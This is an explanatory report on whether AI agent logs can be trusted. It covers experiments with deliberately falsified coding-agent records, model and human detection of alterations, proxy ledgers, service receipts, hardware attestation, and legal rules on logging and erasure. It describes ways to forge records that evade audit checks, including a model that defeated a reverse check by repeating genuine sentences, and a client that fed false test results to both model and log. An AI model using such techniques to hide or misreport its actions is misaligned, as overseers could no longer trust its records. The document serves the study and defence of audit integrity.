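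A language model did the audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated it, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. Human annotators checked other properties from the same audit, but not the main finding. They agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgements, just below the 80 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The code is public, though, and one counterexample would refute the main finding.

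Some records were also incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a research tool that fixes software bugs, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. The saved records contained no false statements and no visible gaps. Of 365 unaltered records from five clients, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

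To test a hash chain, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, an open-source coding tool, and then made the tool write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a paragraph, attributed to the model, stating that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because the records were already false when the client hashed them.

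### Whether a careful reader notices

An experienced reader might be able to spot a false record from its content. Dai and colleagues tested this with records of fourteen coding tasks, eight modelled on real production failures and six from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs. Three language models read the records of 140 runs and named the underlying fault in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of them. The records helped, since the models named the fault in at most 17 per cent of runs when they had only the final code.

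The researchers then copied 115 of the records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Readers saw one copy at a time and had to decide whether someone had altered it. Twenty human volunteers also took part, with three reading each copy.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
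| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 37% | 10% |

According to the paper's summary, the best model detected only half of the alterations. This refers to Claude. Gemini detected far more but also raised many more false alarms. The gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate is almost the same for both models, 44 and 43 points, so which is better depends on how harmful false alarms are. About ten points of Gemini's false-alarm rate came from placeholders that the researchers inserted for repeated text.

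The researchers also made the alterations deliberately hard to find, revising their method until a model shown both copies side by side could not pick the altered one reliably better than chance. That model was right in 57.5 per cent of cases, although a model from another company reached 60.9 per cent. Cruder forgeries would presumably be easier to notice.

The models had particular trouble detecting omissions. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it flagged honest records more often than incomplete ones. The models did better with the invented paragraph, which Claude questioned in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented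 paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to mark which of its citations rested on more than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. They did not identify the fault more often when the researchers gave them an outside record of the run. The researchers compared the two records mechanically to find alterations, rather than asking the models to do it.

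### An outside ledger

That outside record, which the paper calls a ledger, relies on the client having to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues put a proxy between the client and the model to record every request and reply. A separate recorder logged every program that started, every file that changed and, in later runs, each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The client could not write to the ledger, and in the strictest test its only network connection went through the proxy.

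The comparison has two parts. The "query" looks for each ledger message in the client's record and reports any that are missing. The "reverse check" looks for each entry from the client's record in the ledger, to find invented or rewritten entries. The reverse check has to exempt text that the client legitimately writes itself, such as a note that it did not carry out an action.

With such a ledger, an auditor could find the unrecorded e4. The proxy would have logged the model's request to pay 9,500 euros to ACCT-7731, and the query would show that this call is missing from the client's log.

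On the 28 false aider records, the two checks found all 14 omissions and all 14 invented paragraphs. In the two harder tests, they saw one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would:

| Test | Omissions found | Inventions found | Rewrites found | Total | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs, three clients, all rules fixed in advance | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
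| DeepSeek runs, five clients, some exemptions added later | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the original exemptions |

The false-alarm figure in the second test is unreliable because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had written beforehand, the check flagged almost a third of the clean records. Most of these false alarms concerned the final tool output of a run, which the client never sends back to the model.

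The GPT-5.5 test avoids this problem because the researchers committed every rule before the first run. It produced no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent. The count of zero also covers only the reverse check. The query reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. SWE-agent refused a reply in 19 runs, so the query may have missed some dropped calls.

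To test whether the check raised few false alarms only because its exemptions were too generous, the researchers compared each clean record from both tests with the ledger of a different run. The check flagged all 199. They later ran two more clients under the frozen rules. The checks found 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of 56 clean records.

They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the reverse check would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. In the purchasing agent's log, a forger could use this to add a second copy of a real request for a 4,800-euro payment. A one-line change that lets each ledger entry match only once stopped all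 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one client.

### What the ledger cannot see

The model side of the ledger contains only what passes between client and model. If the bank's answer to e4 arrives just before the session ends and the client never sends it to the model, the proxy has no copy of it. The other recorder records the exit code of the program that sent the payment, but not the bank's answer. The reverse check also does not cover the prompts the client writes, so a forger could put a false statement in them.

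A client can also give the model and the log the same false data. Dai and colleagues built a client that changed failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them, and the proxy logged the false results. The test program's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. Exit codes may work less well for payments, because a program can finish normally even though the bank refused the transfer.

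If the firm's own code pays the bank without a request from the model, the proxy records nothing about the payment. The recorder on the machine might log that a program started, but that entry would not include the amount or the recipient.

The ledger also relies on an honest operator. The purchasing firm would normally run the proxy and the recorder, so it could delete e4 from both the ledger and the log. The model provider also stores copies of the model calls, and an auditor who can get them has evidence that the firm cannot change, though only about what the model received and requested. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the copies retrieved from the provider matched the ledger byte for byte on all 708 model calls.

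All the tests used coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and the researchers planted the alterations themselves. The results show that the comparison works on realistic records, but they don't measure how often operators falsify records.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The bank can better prove what happened to the payment. In Sello, the receipt system Figuera proposes, every participating service signs a receipt for each call it gets from an agent. Suppose the purchasing firm runs the agent for a customer and pays from the customer's account. Figuera calls the customer in this case the owner, who holds a private key for reading the receipts.

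1. The agent sends the bank a payment request with a signed authorization token, which contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The bank checks the token's signature and makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the answer, the result and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
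5. The bank sends it to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

The token has to contain the encryption key. Otherwise, the agent could give the bank a different key, and the owner could not read the receipts. The token issuer's signature covers the key, so replacing the key invalidates the token. This protects the customer only if the firm cannot get the issuer to sign a token containing the firm's own key.

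To find the receipts, the owner hashes the token and searches the logs for the hash. The owner confirms that each receipt names the log that returned it and checks the receipt's inclusion proof against the cosigned root. The owner then looks up the bank's public key in a signed registry, verifies the bank's signature and decrypts the receipt.

If the client recorded e4 as 950 euros, the owner can hash that version of the request and see that the result does not match the hash in the bank's receipt. If the client never recorded e4, the receipt still proves that the agent made a successful call to the bank at 10:00:14. The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so it doesn't show the amount unless the bank adds it in an optional field. If the bank doesn't add it, the owner has to look at the bank statement.

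Signed receipts need little storage or computing time. Each one takes 467 bytes, however large the request. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Figuera estimates that an owner could verify 100,000 receipts with about 32 seconds of processor time. These times exclude the time needed to reach a real log. A bank can avoid that delay by answering the agent first and publishing the receipt afterwards, but it could then lose the receipt in a crash between the two steps.

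If the purchasing firm is the owner, it can refuse to decrypt the receipts for an auditor. An auditor who knows the token's hash can still count the receipts in the public log. If there are two receipts from the bank but only one logged payment, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the receipts' contents.

### What service receipts miss

Sello produces evidence only of actions that involve a participating service. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental security limitation. If the firm pays through a bank that does not issue receipts, the owner cannot tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish regular heartbeats, so that a missing one would be a warning, but has not worked out how to stop the operator from blocking the heartbeats.

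A bank that colludes with the firm can sign a false receipt or none at all. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A purchase might produce receipts from the bank, the supplier's ordering system and a delivery company, and the firm would need all three to collude. If a payment involves only the bank, the owner has no other receipt to compare with the bank's.

A service can also sign the same event twice. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if their service, token, action, request, answer and time (rounded down to the second) all match. The bank could get around this by signing the second receipt with a later time. Two genuine 4,800-euro payments made within the same second could also count as duplicates, unless each request or answer contained a unique reference.

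Like the log servers described earlier, a log can leave matching receipts out of its search results. An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read past receipts.

These problems are theoretical until services issue receipts. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that services had no reason to adopt Sello, because regulators did not require it, users did not ask for it and there was no commercial pressure. Payment systems could create a reason by settling only with services that issue receipts, and services with receipts might be able to charge more, but neither had happened. Without receipts, an auditor has to rely on the records that services already keep for their own purposes, such as bank statements.

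### Gateways and two-sided signatures

An operator can get a second record without the bank's cooperation by sending the agent's traffic through a gateway that logs what it forwards, like the sidecar described earlier. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a component outside the agent's control, which then writes the second record.

A gateway, like a sidecar, gives little protection against a firm that runs it. AgentROA, a draft format in Figuera's survey, sends a gateway's receipts to a public log, but the operator controls the gateway. The public log keeps the firm from changing a receipt later, but not from configuring the gateway to skip e4. Pipelock, another tool in the survey, distinguishes a signer run by the operator from one run by an independent third party, but by May 2026 it had shipped only the operator-run kind.

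Signet supports two-sided signing, in which the tool server adds its own signature to the response. If the server belongs to the bank, this signature is a service receipt. But according to Signet's project description, the feature is for users who "control both sides", in which case both signatures come from the firm. Signet can also run as a proxy in front of a server whose software is unchanged. According to Signet's release notes, the proxy then adds the second signatures to a local log, so they are not evidence from the server's owner.

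| | Gateway run by the operator | Signet's two-sided signing | Sello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The operator's gateway | The tool server, or a proxy in front of it | The receiving service |
| Does the service need new software? | No | Yes, unless a proxy signs | Yes |
| Where the receipts go | Usually the operator's storage | A local log | A public log, encrypted for the owner |
| Does it expose a payment the operator hides? | No | Only if another company runs the server and keeps a copy | Yes, if the service participates honestly and the log returns the receipt |

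### What hardware attestation adds

Another approach, called remote attestation, is to prove which software wrote the log. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program's code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved version can tell whether the firm was running it.

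TRACE is a draft standard that applies remote attestation to AI agents. Its records combine the measurement with the model's name, hashes of the policy in force and of the tool-call transcript, and the number of calls. Version 0.1 supports certain processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August from OPAQUE, which had developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents use the standard.

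With TRACE, the hardware can prove that approved code produced a transcript with a certain hash, but it cannot verify what the bank reports. If the bank falsely reports that a payment failed, approved code will record the failure, and the attestation will still be valid. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far in saying, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that general adoption of TRACE would make it possible to "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

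*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a draft describing a similar design, is more careful and states that linking an action record to attested hardware does not turn a self-reported action into an independently observed fact. In its payment example, an auditor still compares the agent's record with the service's. Sokolov tested part of the design with an emulated security chip. The verifying software accepted the approved configuration and rejected both a different measurement and a chip attestation with one altered byte. The experiment did not test the action record or whether a reported outcome was true.

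Attestation can still provide some evidence that the log is complete. Suppose the approved client always logs a payment before sending it, and the network gives the agent no other route to the bank. An auditor who has examined that code and the network rules has good reason to believe that e4 would be in the log if the agent had made the payment. Zhao's proof does not apply here, because hiding a payment would require changing something the auditor can check.

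The auditor then depends on having understood the approved code correctly. The unmodified release of SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records. Attestation would have confirmed that the release was genuine, but the calls would still have been missing.

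## What laws and draft standards ask of agent logs

Laws and draft standards set four requirements for agent logs, and a log can meet one while failing the other three. The EU's AI and data protection laws expressly require operators to keep logs and to delete personal data from them. Draft standards add that logs must be tamper-evident and that someone independent must write them, but these drafts are binding only if a contract adopts them.

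### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, lists the purposes of these logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

High-risk systems include AI that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness, and safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require the purchasing firm to log e4, the 9,500-euro payment to an unapproved account. If the firm also used an agent to rank job applicants, it would have to log that agent's work.

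Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. Each duty covers only logs that the company itself controls, and neither obliges a receiving service, such as a small tool server, to keep its record of an agent's call.

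None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence, and a text file that the firm's administrator can edit would satisfy their wording. The Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, though one could argue that an editable log does not provide the traceability Article 12 is meant to ensure. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might justify requiring protection against intruders, but it hardly applies to a firm that edits its own log.

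Fines give companies some reason not to falsify logs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that handed over a falsified log could be fined, but only if somebody noticed the falsification. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, which makes later deletion unlawful but does not make it detectable.

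The same regulation postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The regulation's stated reasons for the changes include the late arrival of technical standards.

Systems already in use on those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm that introduced an applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without a logging duty under the Act. The amendments left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but the Commission's guidelines must cover Articles 12 and 26 and could still address the protection of logs.

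### ISO and European standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. No standard for AI logging has that status yet.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is close to publication or already out. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it as under publication, in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN about the planned German edition, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The published abstracts describe common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and do not mention protection against alteration. *Artificial intelligence*,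 from the joint European standards committee CEN/CLC, gave 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition.

The committee is also drafting its own standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging as part of a framework for trustworthy AI. According to CEN/CLC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. If it is published on time, companies will have about six months to apply the standard before the first logging duties begin.

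### Internet-Drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Each draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Zhao points out that a "MUST" in a draft is a requirement for software that implements it and creates no legal duty. A customer could still make a draft's requirements binding on the operator by writing them into a contract.

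The clearest demand for tamper evidence is in AIMS, a draft on the identity and permissions of AI agents. The IETF's WIMSE working group adopted an earlier proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), and replaced it with AIMS. The proposal's authors include staff of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. Adoption gives a draft more standing than an individual submission, but the group can still change or abandon it. Kasselman and colleagues sought only "Informational" status for their July version, which they described as a proposal of best practices.

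Zhao quotes AIMS as stating that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", but the quoted sentence doesn't specify whose tampering must be detectable. A signed hash chain in the firm's own database would reveal tampering by a storage administrator but not by the firm itself. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, lists the required contents as the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision, a correlation identifier, and information about attestation or risk. Zhao counts seven minimum fields and notes that they include the requested action but not arguments such as a recipient. A conforming record could therefore show that the agent had permission to make a payment at the bank but omit the 9,500-euro amount and the account number, so it would equally fit the 4,800-euro payment to the approved supplier.

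Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, an individual draft of August 2026, is more detailed. It requires a hash chain and makes signatures optional. Stone's AIVS, the portable archive format, also combines a chain with an optional signature.

Sharif bases the choice of who writes the records on the agent's trust level, which runs from L0 to L4 and measures how well others have verified the agent's identity. At L0 and L1, the agent may write its own records and should declare this in the first record of a session. If a record does not name its writer, readers have to assume that the agent wrote it. From L2 upwards, a component independent of the agent should write the records and sign them with its own key. In these drafts, "should" permits exceptions for good reasons.

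The scale measures identity, not the harm an agent could do. A system that ranks job applicants could stay at L1, write its own log and still conform. The draft's stricter rules for high-risk systems specify when to write a record, such as before a payment, but not who writes it.

The rule on independent signing also conflicts with the draft's verification procedure. An independent gateway should sign with its own key, but verifiers have to check every signature with the agent's public key, so they would reject the gateway's genuine signatures. The next version could fix this by having verifiers use the key of the component named in each record.

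| Demand | EU law | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), for high-risk systems | AIMS and Agent Audit Trail |
| Make it tamper-evident | No express demand in the AI Act | AIMS; Agent Audit Trail, through a hash chain |
| Have someone independent write it | No demand in the AI Act | Agent Audit Trail, as a recommendation from L2 |
| Delete personal data from it | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 17, with exceptions | Agent Audit Trail, through replacement records |

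### Legal claims in the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif presents the format as a direct match for the AI Act, but several of the draft's statements about the Act are wrong.

| The draft's claim | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The Act applies in full from 2 August 2026 | The logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards | Article 12 contains no such requirement |
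| Article 12 sets the six-month minimum | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) set it |
| Article 12(1) requires a record of each period of use | Article 12(3) requires this, and only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 12(4) covers credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph; Article 19(2) covers the logs of financial institutions |
| The record-keeping rules do not require personal data | For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the input data behind a match and the identity of the people who verified the result |

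The draft appeared on 19 August with a start date that the EU had already changed in an amendment published on 24 July. The supposed duty to follow recognised standards resembles a sentence that was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final Act. BAUER GROUP makes a similar mistake by listing the four items in Article 12(3) as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general.

Sharif's draft also misidentifies the two logging standards. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the AI system life cycle, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338, and prEN 18229-1 as a standard on transparency. A buyer can therefore learn little from its claims to support the two standards.

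These errors matter to a customer whose vendor cites the draft as proof of legal compliance, because the Act requires neither this format nor a hash chain. They do not affect how the hash chain works.

### Logs as evidence in court

If the dispute over e4 reaches a US court, whoever presents the log must first authenticate it, which means giving the court enough reason to find that the log is what they claim it is. Since 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person's written certification to replace a witness for this purpose. The party presenting the log must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

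Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. A qualified person, such as an engineer who explains how the client writes an event after each tool call, certifies that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. A technician usually compares the hashes of the copy and the original.

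That comparison shows that the copy matches the file the technician found. If the firm changed e4 on 15 September and the technician copied the log in October, the hashes would still match. A chain head the auditor noted on 14 September would help more because it predates the dispute.

Certification settles whether a log is authentic, but not whether its contents are true. If a client records 950 euros instead of 9,500, the log is authentic but the entry is false. The opposing side can produce the bank statement or question whether the client gives accurate results. It can also object on other grounds, such as hearsay. If the log contains a manager's statement of approval, the court may have to decide whether that statement is admissible as evidence of what the manager did.

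The EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services bars courts from rejecting an electronic timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp is qualified, meaning that it comes from a provider under official supervision, courts must also presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. Anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise. Sharif recommends outside timestamps at trust level L3 and above but does not require a qualified provider, so an operator who wants the presumption has to choose one.

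A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added electronic ledgers, which it defines as sequences of records that ensure the records' integrity and chronological order. Records in a qualified ledger are presumed intact and in the correct order, but only qualified providers may run one. The purchasing firm's own hash chain might count as an electronic ledger, but it would not be a qualified one.

Neither presumption covers whether a record's contents are true. If the client sent the false 950-euro event to a qualified ledger, a court would presume that the record was intact and in the right place in the sequence, but not that the amount was correct.

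### Deleting an event from a hash chain

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. Suppose the account in e4 belongs to a self-employed plumber who asks the purchasing firm to erase her details. If the firm simply deleted e4, it would break the chain.

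The firm may be entitled to refuse for a time. Article 17 exempts data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's retention duty could be such an obligation, but under Article 19 that duty does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Because each law makes an exception for the other, a cautious operator would keep the logged event and remove as much personal data from it as possible.

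Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for 12 months, twice the Act's minimum, so an operator might have to show that the system's purpose justifies the extra months. Sharif's draft also instructs operators to answer erasure requests within 30 days by replacing the affected records, but doesn't mention the exceptions.

A replacement record keeps the original's identifier, time and `prev_hash`, and puts a note of the deletion in place of the content. It also stores the hash of the original in a field called `tombstone_hash`. With the fictitious hashes used earlier, the log would look like this, where t4 replaces e4:

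```
e3   hash 58be
t4   prev_hash 58be   tombstone_hash e94d   hash 20c7
e5   prev_hash e94d
```

The link between t4 and e5 is broken because t4 hashes to 20c7, but e5 contains e94d. t4 also stores e94d so that verifiers can accept the break, but anyone can copy that value from e5. The draft has the replacement keep the old signature, which no longer matches the content, and does not require a new one. A storage administrator without the signing key could therefore remove e4, write t4 and give a data protection request as the reason. The exception prevents the chain from exposing this deletion as tampering, because a verifier cannot tell a lawful erasure from a forgery.

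The draft's verification procedure does not account for replacement records. It flags every broken link as tampering and checks every signature, so a lawful deletion fails both checks. The draft also omits the event name "record_deleted" from its list of permitted values.

A signed deletion event at the end of the chain would solve most of this. It would contain e4's hash and the reason for the deletion, and the log server would countersign it. Verifiers would accept t4 only if they found that event. The administrator could then no longer disguise a deletion without the client's key. The firm still could, unless it had to show the auditor the plumber's request.

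Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* gateway can remove sensitive content without breaking the hash chain. It encrypts content such as messages and tool arguments and stores it in separate database columns. Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, but not the encrypted content. After the retention period, the gateway clears the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction as a new entry in the chain. The chain still verifies because the row and its hash remain.

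However, Kodathala allows the log to include the reason for a refusal, such as the path of a file the agent was not allowed to open. If that path contains a person's name and the row hash covers the reason, the firm cannot erase the name without breaking the chain. A designer has to decide in advance which fields may contain personal data and keep all of them out of the hash.

Kodathala calls this method crypto-erasure, a term that more often means destroying an encryption key. The paper describes a single master key for all sensitive columns, so destroying it would make everyone's data unreadable. Clearing the columns leaves older backups unchanged, and anyone with the master key can still read them.

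To erase one person's data by destroying a key, the gateway would need a separate key for each person or event. Destroying the plumber's key would make her data unreadable in every backup, provided no backup contained the key.

| | Replacement record | Cleared columns | Destroyed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain after the deletion | One broken link, which verifiers have to excuse | Intact | Intact, if the encrypted data stay in place |
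| Old backups | Still contain the data | Still contain the data, readable with the master key | Contain only unreadable data, if no copy of the key survives |
| Trace of the deletion | An unsigned note in the replaced record | A new entry in the chain | None, unless the software adds one |

Copies held by the log server or the customer make the log hard to falsify, but the firm also has to get the plumber's details erased from any copy of e4 they hold.

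### Hashes of guessable data

All three methods can leave a hash of the deleted content in the log. As described earlier, an outsider can try to guess that content by hashing plausible values until one matches. Sharif writes that the content fingerprint, a hash of an action's complete content, "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", but that does not prevent this guessing.

The draft's own example shows how easy it can be to recover hashed data. In its record of the sanctions check, the input hash begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 hash of the word "test". The payment's parameters hash begins like the hash of the single character "2". A reader who recognises these hashes has recovered the hidden data, although the values here are obviously placeholders.

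An outsider can recover a hashed birth date by trying every possible date. A century has about 36,500 of them, and at Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, an ordinary computer can try them all in under half a second. If the parameters hash of e4 covers the amount and the account number, an outsider who knows the amount has to test only the 10,000 numbers from ACCT-0000 to ACCT-9999, which takes a tenth of a second. A long email is practically impossible to guess word for word, but someone who has a copy can use the hash to confirm that the agent handled it.

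Under the GDPR, information remains personal data as long as someone can link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A hash whose input can be recovered in a tenth of a second will often meet that test. Sharif tells operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form", but also recommends keeping the content hash in the replacement record after an erasure. If the content was short or predictable, keeping its hash may undo the erasure.

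The old signature can cause the same problem because it still matches the original record, though not the replacement. An outsider who can fill in the other fields can use the client's public key to test guesses at the missing content. A random nonce in the original, which the draft makes optional, prevents this if the firm deletes the nonce along with the content, because the outsider would then have to guess both.

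The usual remedy is the one in Farley's optional method for hiding fields, which adds random bytes, known as a salt, before hashing:

```
h = SHA-256(salt, account number)
```

With a secret 16-byte salt, an outsider would have to try about 2^128 values for each possible account number. The log contains only *h*, and the firm stores the salt and the account number elsewhere. While both exist, the firm can show them to an auditor, who recomputes *h* to confirm that the log refers to this account. To erase the plumber's account number, the firm deletes both. The chain stays intact, and nobody can use *h* to test guesses unless a copy of the salt survives.
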